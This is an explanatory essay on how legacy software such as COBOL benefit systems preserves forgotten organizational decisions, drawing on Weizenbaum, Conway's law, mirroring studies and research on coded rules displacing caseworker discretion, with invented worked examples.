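# How Software Keeps an Organization's Decisions in Force After Its Authors Leave

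## What does it mean to say that code holds an organization's decisions?

Governments, banks and insurers run much of their daily business through computer programs. A program works out who qualifies for a benefit, how much to charge for a late payment, and which claims staff should review. Somebody once decided each of these things on the organization's behalf, and the program repeats the decision every time it runs, even after that person has retired and everyone else has forgotten the reason for it. Such programs can stay in use for decades. GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, lists a system at the Department of Defense that is 60 years old and one at the Treasury that is 59.

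### Source code, mainframes and legacy systems

Source code is the text that programmers write, which another program, usually a compiler, turns into instructions that a machine can carry out. Programmers can add comments, which are notes in ordinary language, but the compiler skips them, so the program runs the same whether they are thorough, wrong or missing. Programmers must therefore specify exactly what a program should do, but it will work even if they never record why.

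COBOL (Common Business Oriented Language) appeared in 1959 and became the first high-level programming language widely used in business. Commands in a high-level language look more like words and sums than like the machine's own instructions. Fewer and fewer people can maintain COBOL. Both Treasury systems in the review run on COBOL and assembly language, a low-level kind of code from the 1950s that typically works only on the make of computer it was first written for.

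Much COBOL runs on mainframes, large computers that operate continuously and process very high volumes of transactions. According to IBM's *What is a mainframe?*, every machine once needed its own custom software. In 1964 IBM released the System/360, a line of computers on which a program for one model would run on any other. IBM still advertises "decades of application compatibility across generations", so a customer can replace the hardware and keep the code. It also reports that 43 of the world's top 50 banks use mainframes as their core platform, though that figure comes from IBM's own research institute.

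Old software of this sort is called a legacy system, but the term is loosely defined. US law defines a legacy system as one that is "outdated or obsolete". The Department of Defense counts a system as legacy when it plans to retire it within three years, so an old system with no planned retirement would not qualify. The department's inspector general asked it in 2024 to reconsider this definition. According to GAO, nobody knows how much legacy technology the federal government has. When the concern is forgotten decisions, a system's age matters less than how much knowledge about it has been lost. In that sense, a legacy system is software still in use whose original authors, tools or assumptions are largely gone.

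### The 26-day rule

Take an invented example. A state agency pays a benefit to people who have lost their jobs, and a COBOL program from the late 1980s handles the claims. For each claim the program finds the longest gap in the applicant's employment record. Somewhere in the middle of it stand these lines:

```
IF GAP-DAYS > 26
    MOVE "REVIEW" TO CLAIM-ROUTE
ELSE
    MOVE "PAY" TO CLAIM-ROUTE
END-IF
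```

A claim with a gap of 26 days goes to payment, but one with a gap of 27 days goes into a queue for manual review, where it may wait for weeks. Nobody at the agency knows why the limit is 26. The staff manual does not mention the number, the code has no comment explaining it, and the programmer left long ago. A limit of 30 days would look like a month and 28 like four weeks, but 26 days matches no common period. That suggests someone chose it for a specific reason, although it could also be a typing error.

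The 26-day test is an embedded rule, a rule of conduct that a program applies whether or not anyone wrote it down outside the code. It is also an unexplained rule, because nobody now at the agency can give its rationale, the reason somebody chose it. Anyone who reads COBOL can see what the five lines do, but not why the rule was chosen.

Suppose the agency had kept the same rule on paper. A clerk would have to read it, remember it and apply it to each file. One clerk might see that a 27-day gap covers a hospital stay and approve the claim anyway. Another might forget the rule, and a third might ask a supervisor what the number is for. The program applies the rule without anyone reading it, which removes these chances to bend, lose or question it.

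The law article *Regulation by Software* (Grimmelmann, 2005) divides this difference into three features. Software is automated, so once a programmer has set it going, it reaches its determinations "without further human intervention". It is also immediate. Law mostly works by punishing people afterwards, whereas software prevents the forbidden act. In the invented agency, nobody has to recover a doubtful payment, because the payment never went out. Software is also plastic, which means that programmers can build almost any system of rules they can imagine and describe precisely. Grimmelmann was answering the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who had grouped software with physical architecture, such as walls and locks, as one of the forces that constrain what people do. Walls and locks are also automated and immediate, but plasticity is more typical of law.

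Princeton CITP's *Regulation by Software*, a blog post about the article, describes two further consequences. Software can impose a rule without disclosing it, and the people concerned cannot agree among themselves to ignore it. An applicant with a 27-day gap sees only that the money has not come. A person eventually reviews the claim, but the 26-day rule, rather than a person, determines which claims need review.

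### Three things the same lines could hold

The number has at least three plausible origins, and what the agency would be free to do about it depends on which is correct.

The programmer may have copied the rule from law or policy. Perhaps a 1986 regulation required a check on any claimant who had been out of work for more than 26 days, and the programmer wrote that requirement in COBOL. The regulation may still be in force, or the legislature may have repealed it in 1994 without anyone telling the people who maintained the program.

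In other cases, the policy left out a detail that the programmer had to supply. A regulation might have told staff to look closely at claims with "a long interruption" in employment. A clerk can apply that phrase without ever setting an exact number of days. A program cannot compare a number of days with the word "long", so a programmer with a deadline picked 26. Whenever code removes ambiguity from a rule, someone has to decide what the words mean. *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, a law article sceptical of rewriting legal rules as code, makes the general point that code seeks to remove the ambiguity and flexibility that legal language often has.

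The number could also reflect how the agency divided its departments. Suppose that in 1988 one department kept the employment records, another paid the claims, and the records department sent over a new tape every 26 days. A longer gap might then have meant only that a tape had not arrived, so it made sense to have someone telephone the records department and ask. In that case, the rule was meant to catch missing tapes, not to check claimants. If the two departments merged in 1996, the rule has served no purpose since, and people have been waiting in the queue unnecessarily.

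The five lines look the same in each case, and a real rule can mix all three: a regulation requires the review, a programmer chose the threshold, and the queue exists because of an old division of labour. The differences matter to anyone who wants to change the rule, because dropping a legal requirement could put the agency in breach of the law, while dropping a programmer's guess would not. People may be surprised to learn that no manager ever approved the guess.

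Programmers fill such gaps in real organizations too. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), describes how Bank of America computerized its operations in the late 1960s. The designers soon discovered that no organized set of rules covered all of banking. Staff had handled anything out of the ordinary informally, often case by case, and this had worked well enough that the bank never needed a formal policy. The computer system did need one, so the project had to establish rules where there had been none. This reduced personal discretion, although nobody had intended it to. Rosenberg's account is brief and meant as an illustration, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

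### Opacity and durability

People who complain about old software tend to conflate its opacity with its durability. A rule in the software is opaque if nobody can say what it is, or if nobody can say why it exists. Its durability is how strongly it resists change.

Opacity and durability are separate properties of a rule. If the 26-day limit were in a statute, with a published explanation from the committee that drafted it, everyone could know the rule and its rationale, but changing it would still take an act of the legislature. If the limit were in a settings file that any supervisor could edit in half a minute, it might be completely opaque, but it would last only until the first supervisor who disliked it changed it. A rule is troublesome when it is both opaque and durable, because the agency can't defend the rule or easily stop applying it.

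Opacity also comes in degrees and depends on who is looking. Rosenberg insists that incomprehensibility does not belong to a computer system as colour belongs to an orange. An airline reservation system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day and baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. In the invented agency, nearly the reverse is true. A maintenance programmer can find the 26-day test in an afternoon, while the claims staff know only that some files turn up in the queue. None of them knows the rationale for the test, and reading the code does not reveal it.

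The ages of the systems in the federal review suggest that decisions held in code can last a long time, but they don't prove it. GAO asked 24 agencies for the systems they most needed to modernize, scored the 69 they named, and picked out the worst 11. These were between 23 and 60 years old, and eight used outdated programming languages. Programmers may have rewritten parts of a 60-year-old program many times, and GAO did not examine how long any particular rule had stood.

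### Weizenbaum's argument

The classic attempt to connect opacity and durability is *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972), an essay in *Science*. Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at MIT, argued that the ordinary way people build large systems makes them opaque, and that their opacity makes them durable.

Weizenbaum first considered programs that rest on a theory, such as Mathlab, which did applied mathematics. Apart from programming errors, a user who thought one of Mathlab's answers was wrong was disputing a mathematical theory that anybody could look up. A program can therefore be large and powerful and still be open to criticism. But management, government and the military also relied on programs with no such theory behind them, which Weizenbaum called "enormous patchworks" of techniques that programmers had strung together until the result worked.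 His examples were the systems that selected targets in Vietnam and the war games at the Pentagon.

Teams build such systems, often over many years. By the time a system comes into use, most of the original programmers have left or moved on to other work. So it is just when people start to depend on the system that no single person, and no small group, can any longer understand its inner workings. (What exactly the departed programmers take with them is a question that the computer scientist Peter Naur later tried to answer with his idea of a program's "theory".)

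Weizenbaum concludes that organizations make decisions by rules and criteria that "no one knows explicitly", and that the system of rules becomes "immune to change". He argues that, without a detailed understanding of how the system works, any substantial modification is very likely to stop it working altogether. Nor can the organization replace the system, because by then too many people depend on it. His example is the operating systems of certain large computers, which no one liked but no one could substantially change or abandon. He adds that such systems can still grow, so each generation passes on a larger system to the next. He also holds that, in a very real sense, these systems have no authors.

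At the invented agency, deleting five lines of COBOL would take a minute. But nobody is sure whether another program counts the claims in the review queue to produce a monthly report, or whether a third uses that report to calculate how many staff to schedule. The person with the power to delete the lines leaves them in place, because they would be blamed if payments stopped on Friday and would get little thanks if nothing happened.

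Weizenbaum offers no measurements, and the operating systems are his only worked case of a system that resists change. "Immune" is surely too strong as a general rule, because critical systems do get replaced or updated, though slowly. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernizing three of the ten that GAO singled out in 2019. The argument also rests on two causes that can occur separately. Changing code is risky when nobody knows the reason for it, and a failure is more serious when other work depends on that code. If somebody at the agency found a 1988 memo that explained the number, people would know the reason again, but deleting the lines might still break the monthly report.

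The idea that software can be immune to change also seems to conflict with Grimmelmann, for whom plasticity is one of software's defining features. The two views are probably compatible, because Grimmelmann says that programmers can implement almost anything that they can describe precisely. A team that starts afresh only has to describe the rules it wants, but a team that inherits a patchwork would first have to describe precisely what the existing code does, and according to Weizenbaum nobody has that description.

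### Wiener's warning

Weizenbaum credited the thought to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that because people put into a machine everything that comes out of it, they can step in and change its policy at any time. He allowed that people can perhaps always understand a machine eventually, but they may not do so until long after it has finished its task, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

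Wiener, though, was concerned with machines' speed and ability to learn, not with programmers leaving. Checkers programs of his day could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He imagined a bottle factory run by a program to maximize production, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier. Weizenbaum kept the conclusion that understanding comes too late, but gave staff turnover as the cause.

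The two are more compatible than this suggests. Late in his article, Wiener says that the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is slower. His example of a slow process is science, in which fifty years are like a day in one person's life, so a single scientist can see only a small part of it. In much the same way, an old benefits program runs for decades, and each person who maintains it sees only a few of those years.

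An organization also outlasts its members, which is why it makes sense to speak of its decisions at all. A group agent is an organized group that holds goals and acts on them as one, even as its members change. (People dispute whether groups literally have goals or whether it is only useful to talk as though they did.) Everyone who worked at the invented agency in 1988 may have left, but the agency still owes the money it borrowed that year and still aims to pay the people entitled to its benefit. It keeps such aims through statutes, budgets, manuals and the training of new staff, all of which need people to read them or pass them on. The agency applies the 26-day rule every working day without needing anyone to read it or pass it on, and none of its members could say what the rule is for.

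## How does an organization's structure get into its software?

If the 26-day limit came from the interval between the records department's tapes, the agency decided only who would do which job, and a programmer wrote code to fit that division of work. Nobody decided that claimants with a 27-day gap should wait.

Conway (1968), in *How Do Committees Invent?*, argued that any group that designs a system is bound to produce a design that copies the group's own communication structure, the pattern of who talks to whom. Conway recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected the paper because he had not proved his thesis. The computing magazine *Datamation* then published it. Fred Brooks named the idea Conway's law in *The Mythical Man-Month*, his book on managing software projects. Researchers who look for the same correspondence in cars, aircraft and other products call it mirroring.

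### Conway's argument

Conway argues that someone has to make part of a large system's design before the design teams exist, because dividing the work among them requires a rough idea of what the parts will be. Each further delegation narrows the range of possible designs, because a team looks for solutions only within its own task, and two teams that can't communicate can't pursue a design that needs them to cooperate closely. He concludes that no design group is "both organized and unbiased".

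He then draws the system as a graph, with circles for the parts and lines for the interfaces, the agreed forms in which parts exchange information. He draws the organization as a graph too, with circles for teams and lines for channels of communication. If two parts exchange information, their builders had to agree on a format, such as which columns of a record hold the date, so they must have communicated.

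Let T(x) be the team that built part x. If parts x and y have an interface, then either T(x) = T(y), meaning one team built both, or T(x) and T(y) have a channel between them. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves links like this a homomorphism. Conway says the two graphs are identical if every part has its own team. If one team built several parts, the organization's graph is a collapsed version of the system's, with those parts merged into a single node.

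Suppose the invented agency gave its 1988 project to three teams, named Records, Claims and Payments, and they built four programs:

| Program | Team | Exchanges data with |
|---|---|---|
| Record loader | Records | Eligibility test |
| Eligibility test | Claims | Record loader, review queue, payment run |
| Review queue | Claims | Eligibility test, payment run |
| Payment run | Payments | Eligibility test, review queue |

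The system has four interfaces. One connects the Claims team's two programs, one connects Records to Claims, and two connect Claims to Payments. Drawing the two Claims programs as a single circle leaves a chain, with Claims between Records and Payments.

The lack of a line between Records and Payments helps explain the 26-day rule. The payment run could have looked up each claimant's employment record before issuing the money, which would have exposed a missing tape at once. But that design needed an agreement between two teams that never met. Claims instead had to guess from a long gap that a tape was missing, so its programmer wrote in the number 26. Whoever divided up the work had ruled out the better design, probably without thinking about tapes.

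Conway calls this reasoning a "proof", in his own quotation marks. In a footnote he concedes that the claim may be trivial, depending on what counts as a meaningful negotiation. If any shared format counts, the builders of two connected programs have negotiated by definition. But the claim can be false if negotiation requires a conversation, because a programmer in Payments might find a file that Claims had written, work out its layout and start reading it without telling anyone. Conway also argues the reverse, that teams have no channel of communication where their parts have no interface. This fails even in the small example, where the builders of the record loader and the review queue talk regularly about the eligibility test although the two parts exchange nothing.

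Conway also argues that many designs could meet any given requirement, and that the organization's structure influences which one gets chosen. Researchers can test this claim, but his own evidence was anecdotal. A contract research organization assigned five people to a COBOL compiler and three to a compiler for ALGOL, another early language. The COBOL compiler ran in five phases and the ALGOL compiler in three.

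He expected the effect to grow with size. The number of possible pairs in a group is roughly half the square of its membership, so ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. A large organization has to restrict who talks to whom so that people can get work done, and communication tends to follow the chain of command. Managers also have a reason to make projects too large, since a manager who misses a deadline without having used every available person looks negligent. Bellotti (2020) likewise holds that badly aligned incentives affect a system, by influencing which tools people choose and complicating later maintenance.

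### Pairs of programs that do the same job

A good test of whether software mirrors the organization that makes it would compare products that do the same job but come from organizations with different structures. *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures* (MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak, 2012) approximates this test by comparing commercial software with open-source software, whose source code anyone may copy and change. Large open-source projects tend to rely on volunteers in many countries, over whom nobody has formal authority. A commercial firm more often has a small full-time team in one place, under one management. If mirroring holds, the volunteers' programs should be more modular, meaning that programmers can change one part without disturbing the others.

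For each program, MacCormack and colleagues worked out which source files depend on which. One file depends on another if it calls a function in that file. A function is a named piece of code that does a particular task. They recorded these dependencies in a design structure matrix, a grid with a row and a column for every file. A 1 in a cell means that the file in that row depends on the file in that column.

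From this grid they calculated the propagation cost, the percentage of files that a change to one randomly chosen file could affect, on average. Their worked example has six files. A depends on B and C, B depends on D, C on E, and E on F. A change to F might therefore require a change to E, then to C, and then to A. Matrix multiplication finds such chains. If M is the grid of direct dependencies, M² contains the chains of two steps and M³ the chains of three. Adding these to M, along with a grid that makes every file depend on itself, gives all the direct and indirect dependencies:

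| File | Files it depends on, itself included | Count |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D, E, F | 6 |
| B | B, D | 2 |
| C | C, E, F | 3 |
| D | D | 1 |
| E | E, F | 2 |
| F | F | 1 |

That fills 15 of the 36 cells in the grid, so the propagation cost is 15/36, or about 42%.

The real programs had hundreds or thousands of files each. In every comparison, the program from the close-knit team had the higher propagation cost (the ratios in the last column are simple division):

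| Type of program | Open-source community | Firm or small team | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.74% | MyBooks, 47.14% | 6.1 |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.25% | StarWriter, 41.77% | 5.1 |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.62% | StarCalc, 54.31% | 2.3 |
| Operating system | Linux (larger version), 7.18% | Solaris, 22.59% | 3.1 |
| Operating system | Linux (smaller version), 7.21% | XNU, 24.83% | 3.4 |
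| Database | MySQL, 11.30% | Berkeley DB, 43.23% | 3.8 |

The widest gap within any pair in MacCormack and colleagues' results, between the two finance programs, is about six to one. They describe the gap as up to a factor of eight, but only a comparison across pairs, such as StarCalc with Linux, comes close to that. Even the smaller gaps are large in practice. In Solaris, a change to one file could affect more than 2,400 others on average.

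Gnumeric has by far the highest propagation cost among the open-source programs, so the researchers looked at who had written it. One person had made almost 40% of the changes, and four people had made about 70%. In Apache, an open-source web server with a very low propagation cost, the top four had made less than 25%. Although Gnumeric was open source, a few people did most of the work, much as in a firm, and its code was less modular. This fits the hypothesis well, although the researchers looked for the explanation only after seeing the anomaly.

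If neither kind of organization tended to write more modular code, the open-source program would be more modular in all five categories about 3% of the time. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there are several others. Firms may care most about speed and features, while an open-source project has to be modular because volunteers could not otherwise understand enough of it to contribute. Volunteers may also choose projects that were already modular. In both cases, the difference would come from what people wanted rather than from who could talk to whom.

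Another problem is that open-source projects often start after a type of product has matured, so their designers can learn from earlier products. This is less of a concern for Linux and Solaris, because both date from the early 1990s and drew on the older UNIX system. MacCormack and colleagues also matched programs by type and size without checking that each pair did exactly the same things, and they used stand-ins for some of the firms' products. Where a firm had released code it once kept secret, they analysed the first public release. They counted Berkeley DB as a close-knit team's work because only a handful of people wrote it, although it had an open-source licence.

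This also doesn't quite test Conway's claim, because it compares scattered groups with close-knit ones and doesn't compare any program's graph with the graph of the people who wrote it.

### How often mirroring holds

Other researchers have made that closer comparison in many industries. Colfer and Baldwin (2016, *The Mirroring Hypothesis*) reviewed 142 studies that looked at both the technical dependencies in a piece of work and the ties among the people doing it, such as regular communication, a shared workplace or a common employer. If Alice, Bob and Carol have one task each, and Bob's depends on Alice's but there are no other dependencies, the hypothesis predicts a tie between Alice and Bob, and none between Carol and either of them.

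Of these studies, 68 asked whether the ties matched the dependencies, and the answer depended heavily on the type of organization:

| Setting | Studies | Mirrored | Partly mirrored | Not mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole industries | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Within one firm | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Buyers and suppliers | 17 | 13 | 1 | 3 |
| Management of knowledge | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Alliances and consortia | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
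| Open collaborative projects | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

Across the 50 studies of firms and industries, 70% of cases showed full mirroring, 22% showed partial mirroring and 8% showed none. Among open collaborative projects, most of which wrote software, 56% showed no mirroring.

The result for open projects seems to conflict with the result from the paired programs, even though Baldwin worked on both. Open-source code may well be modular, as four of the five supportive studies found, but its contributors do not stay inside separate modules. Some studies found short-lived groups that worked closely together, and others found core developers who contributed throughout the program. Colfer and Baldwin think digital technology gives these contributors new ways to coordinate, so they can handle close dependencies without the ties a firm would provide.

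Colfer and Baldwin see mirroring as a way to save mental effort, since it brings together the people who are likely to face a problem jointly and lets everyone else ignore it. Nobody has to plan this, because people set up contacts where they keep needing them. But a firm whose staff know only their own modules may miss a better design that cuts across them. This happened to established makers of photolithography equipment, which prints circuits onto chips. Many successful firms therefore depart from mirroring by keeping knowledge of more parts of a product than they make.

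A firm can also deliberately design software that doesn't mirror its own structure. When outside volunteers rejected the Mozilla browser's code as too complex, a team at Netscape made it more modular without changing what it did. Colfer and Baldwin point out that this contradicts the law as Conway stated it, because a tight-knit group produced a loosely connected design. Conway's word "constrained" therefore seems too strong, and mirroring looks more like what happens when nobody tries to prevent it.

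The review offers only indirect support for mirroring in old government and banking systems. Of its studies, 39 cover software and two cover banking, and its list of industries does not include public administration. Four studies of firms found no mirroring at all, and three of those were about software. The search for studies ended in 2015, too early to include any on AI agents that write software together.

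### Windows Vista

Conway's law concerns the shape of software, but an organization's structure might also affect how well the software works. In *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008) examined Windows Vista, which had more than 50 million lines of code in 3,404 binaries, the files of machine code that make up the finished product. They calculated eight organizational measures for each binary, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of them had left the company, and the lowest level of the hierarchy at which one manager's staff had made three-quarters of the edits. They then used these measures in a statistical model to predict which binaries would be prone to failure in the first six months after release.

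Of the binaries the model flagged, 86.2% were failure-prone, and it flagged 84.0% of all the failure-prone ones. The researchers also built five models from more conventional measures, and all five scored lower on both counts. The closest overall used code churn, the amount of recent change in the code, and scored 78.6% and 79.9%. A model based on code complexity scored 79.3% and 66.0%.

However, one of the eight measures in the best-performing model was not purely organizational. It counted how often engineers had edited a binary, and the churn model used much the same count. Vista is also a single product from one unusually large company. And a binary that many distant teams edit may fail because the teams misunderstand one another, whether or not its internal divisions match the divisions between teams. The result is good evidence that organization matters to software, but only indirect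 evidence for mirroring.

Nagappan and colleagues also counted how many engineers had worked on earlier versions of Windows. On average, 31 engineers worked on each Vista binary that had already shipped in an earlier version. Only two of them had worked on the same binary for Windows Server 2003, the release just before, so far more of the code than of the staff carried over between the two releases.

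### Traces of past organization charts

A company can reorganize in a week, but rewriting a large program can take years. If each structure shapes only the code written or rewritten while it lasts, an old program should reflect several structures at once. The invented agency merged its records and claims departments in 1996. Suppose it then split the merged department into northern and southern offices in 2003, each with its own programmers, and reunited them in 2015. The code today might still have one boundary between records and claims and another between north and south, although the agency is no longer divided either way.

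This explanation is plausible, but researchers have not tested it much. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Socio-Technical Congruence*, Betz, Moss and colleagues analysed 76 papers that cited Conway and found 15 that reported evidence for or against his law, with more for it than against. Those papers covered whether an organization and its software matched, and sometimes how closely, but not how the match changed over time. Yet software does outlast the teams that design it. Ericsson began developing one large product in Sweden in 2001 and added developers in India in 2004. It moved all the work to India during 2009 and 2010, which left a new organization working on the existing design.

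Betz and colleagues conjecture that when an organization changes, its software will sooner or later change to match, and vice versa. They call this a "rubber band effect." They do not know how long it takes, or whether a sudden enough change could break the link altogether. They proposed a long-term study to find out, but reported no results from it.

If they are right, traces of old structures should gradually fade. Mathias Verraes, a software consultant, gives reasons to think many will not. In *Conway's Law Doesn't Apply to Rigid Designs* (2022), he argues that software follows the organization only as far as its design is flexible enough to change. In old systems the parts often depend on one another so heavily that changing one disturbs the rest, along with the habits of staff and customers. The chief technology officer of one client told him, "We reorganised, but the system didn't get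 the memo." When Verraes consulted Conway, Conway replied that he thought of the relationship as "a constraint and no more".

In one of Verraes's cases, a founding arrangement survived in this way. The chief executive and the technology chief of a company in a heavily regulated field agreed at the start that the engineers would not deal with the regulations. The engineers built general tools for making forms and rules, and non-technical experts used them to create features for customers. A few years later, the software, the product and the management all reflected this division. Anything the tools couldn't do had to go to the engineers, which required decisions about budgets and priorities and often led to shortcuts that made the next change harder. By then, in Verraes's judgement, rearranging the teams alone could not change the system.

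Programs can also contain boundaries from organizations their authors never belonged to. Muratori (2022) argues this in the lecture *The Only Unbreakable Law*, according to a written summary. Modern programs rely on libraries (collections of ready-made code) and other components that outsiders supply. Muratori treats these as additional organization charts because they limit communication as departments do. His example is OpenGL, a layer of software between programs and graphics cards. Before OpenGL, programs controlled the cards directly and had to change whenever the hardware did. OpenGL removed that burden, but programmers could no longer tune their work to a particular card.

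The claim that code holds several past organizational structures at once is still an inference from mirroring and slow rewriting, though the consultants' and programmers' examples fit it. Ball, who writes the programming newsletter *Register Spill*, asks how long an organization takes to put its stamp on a product but doesn't answer. Measuring this would require dating the parts of an old program and comparing the boundaries between them with the organization charts of each period, which none of these writers did.

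### When software shapes the teams

An organization's software can also shape its structure. Think Insights, a management website, quotes Allan Kelly's reversal of Conway's law, which says that organizations with long-lived systems adopt a structure modelled on the system. That sounds plausible for any organization that has had the same software for decades. When new managers find a payments program and a records program already running, the obvious choice is to put a team in charge of each.

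Some of the strongest evidence in the review of 142 studies concerns how product design affects organizational structure. In all seven industry studies that found mirroring, a more modular product design came first, and the industry then broke up to match it. Colfer and Baldwin cite the computer industry after IBM's System/360, which they describe as the first modular computer system. Because its parts were separable, specialist firms could enter the market and make some of them. These studies cover whole industries, where competition drives out firms that do not fit the new design. A government agency faces much less of this pressure, so its structure could remain mismatched with its software for longer.

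There are signs that software also shapes the organizations that build it. Betz and colleagues summarize an interview study at several industrial companies, including Volvo and Ericsson, in which most interviewees reported that the organization often mirrored the system, as well as the system mirroring the organization. Gnumeric, a spreadsheet program, fell from a peak of more than 50 contributors to between 10 and 15 after its first year. MacCormack and colleagues suggest that its tightly connected code may have been a major reason, since newcomers had to understand so much of it before they could safely change anything. If so, a few people wrote code that suited a small group, and this helped keep the group small.

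At the invented agency, the review queue kept filling after the departments merged, so the agency set up a review unit with a supervisor, a budget and a training course. New staff learn in the course that a gap of more than 26 days makes a claim a "review case". The 26-day limit was originally the interval between two tapes, but it now determines how many people the unit employs, and they have every reason to assume that it is agency policy.

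## How do programmers end up making policy?

A rule like the 26-day limit can enter a program at several points. A law becomes code through a series of documents, and each writer has to decide something that the previous one left open.

### From statute to test

Programmers may have to translate into code laws as complicated as the one on food stamps, a US benefit for buying food. The law professor Danielle Citron explains in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that this law limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. Citron suggests that programmers may be tempted to code the three-month rule without the exceptions.

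Even one exception can cause trouble. Suppose the invented agency also pays a food benefit under this clause: "An unemployed adult without children may receive assistance for three months. This limit does not apply to a person who is medically unfit for work." Six steps lead from the clause to a working program:

| Step | Who does it | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Legislature | There is a limit, and it is three months |
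| Regulation | Agency lawyers | "Unemployed" means working fewer than 20 hours a week |
| Manual | Policy staff | A claimant with no doctor's certificate on file counts as fit |
| Requirements document | An analyst, often a contractor's | The system must check both the limit and the medical exception |
| Program | A programmer | Whether months of illness use up the three months |
| Test | A tester | Which claimants to try, and what the right answer is for each |

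The lawyers turned a vague word into a number, and the policy staff supplied a default for missing information. The analyst listed two checks but didn't explain how one affects the other, so the programmer has to work that out.

Suppose a claimant called Ruth receives the benefit in January, February and March, and is unfit for work only in February. In April she is well but still unemployed, and she claims again. On one reading, the exception only stops the agency from cutting people off while they are ill, so Ruth has had her three months of assistance and has reached the limit. On the other reading, the limit did not apply to her in February, so that month doesn't count and she has a month left.

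A program that follows the first reading runs one line at the end of every month it pays for:

```
ADD 1 TO MONTHS-USED
```

On the second reading, the program checks her health before it counts the month:

```
IF FIT-FOR-WORK = "Y"
    ADD 1 TO MONTHS-USED
END-IF
```

Both programs then put the same test to each new claim:

```
IF MONTHS-USED >= 3 AND FIT-FOR-WORK = "Y"
    MOVE "DENY" TO CLAIM-DECISION
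ELSE
    MOVE "PAY" TO CLAIM-DECISION
END-IF
```

| Month | Fit for work? | Months used, first reading | Months used, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| February | No | 2 | 1 |
| March | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| April claim | Yes | Denied | Paid |

A lawyer could defend either result. A programmer working only from the requirements document may never notice that there was a choice, and the first version is shorter. Testing won't necessarily reveal it either. If the tester tries one claimant who is always well and another who is always ill, both programs give the same answers. They differ only for someone who falls ill and recovers. The default in the manual matters too, because if Ruth's certificate never reaches her file, the agency will record her as fit in February and deny her April claim on both readings. (Some researchers have designed formal languages for legislation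 to bring out such choices while lawyers are still drafting.)

Citron gives several reasons why policy changes when programmers translate it into code. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, and programmers rarely know much about benefits law. Governments often hire the same contractors for very different schemes, which makes specialist knowledge even less likely. Thirty-eight states had hired contractors to build and oversee their systems for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and 20 of them had hired the same firm, EDS. Programmers may also automate a habit that frontline staff developed to cope with an unclear rule, which turns that habit into a rule for everyone.

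Programmers can also influence which policies officials choose. Citron reports an account from Massachusetts in which technology specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. The code may then match the policy perfectly, but only because officials chose one that was easy to code.

### From caseworkers to system designers

Officials had to interpret vague rules long before they had computers. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how the power to interpret rules moved from one group of people to another. They start with "street-level bureaucrats", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for public employees who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits or penalties. Lipsky argued in 1980 that these employees' daily decisions effectively become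 public policy.

Officials in the Dutch student grants department used to judge whether each applicant was gifted and poor enough for a grant. Many of them knew the students, and they might ring one to ask how things were going. They also gave one girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. The head of the department once saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education.

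In the mid-1960s the department began using computers to store information and print decisions. Standard printed decisions needed standard categories, which in turn needed standard information about each applicant, so automating one step pushed the department to formalize the steps before it. By the early 1980s an officer could do little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and in practice pressed a button to accept it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. By about 2000 students increasingly entered their own data, and the organization was becoming what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build and connect systems and no longer handle individual cases.

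Traffic fines changed more abruptly. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a speeding driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine, and a judge might consider why the driver had been speeding. The Netherlands then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large computer system. Cameras photograph number plates, and a central agency sends out fixed fines without anyone judging the case. The new law no longer allowed a prosecutor to reduce a fine if the driver proved that a road sign had been missing.

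Bovens and Zouridis conclude that designers, legal policy staff and computing experts have become the new street-level bureaucrats. These people choose definitions, fix the meaning of vague terms, and decide how processes connect. A designer who misreads a rule affects everyone the system covers, rather than just the people on one caseworker's caseload. In the student grants system, for example, the designers encoded one interpretation of the rules on travel expenses, and an administrative court later rejected it. Courts can still overrule designers, at least when someone brings a case.

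The study covered two large Dutch agencies that handle routine legal decisions, and it leaves open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. Laws with an if/then structure are much easier to automate than laws that tell officials to weigh several interests. In both cases, politicians approved the new regulations and the spending on technology, but they never explicitly debated whether discretion should move to the designers.

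### Why coded rules escape notice and comment

A US agency usually has to consult the public before it creates a new rule or substantially changes how it interprets an old one. In this process, called notice and comment, the agency publishes the proposed rule, invites comments, and issues a final version that responds to them and explains its basis. Citron argues that programmers who alter a rule while coding it have in effect made a new one without going through this process. Agencies had not published the source code of the benefit systems she discusses, and vendors often owned it. The public could not see the new rules or comment on them, and administrators could not review them.

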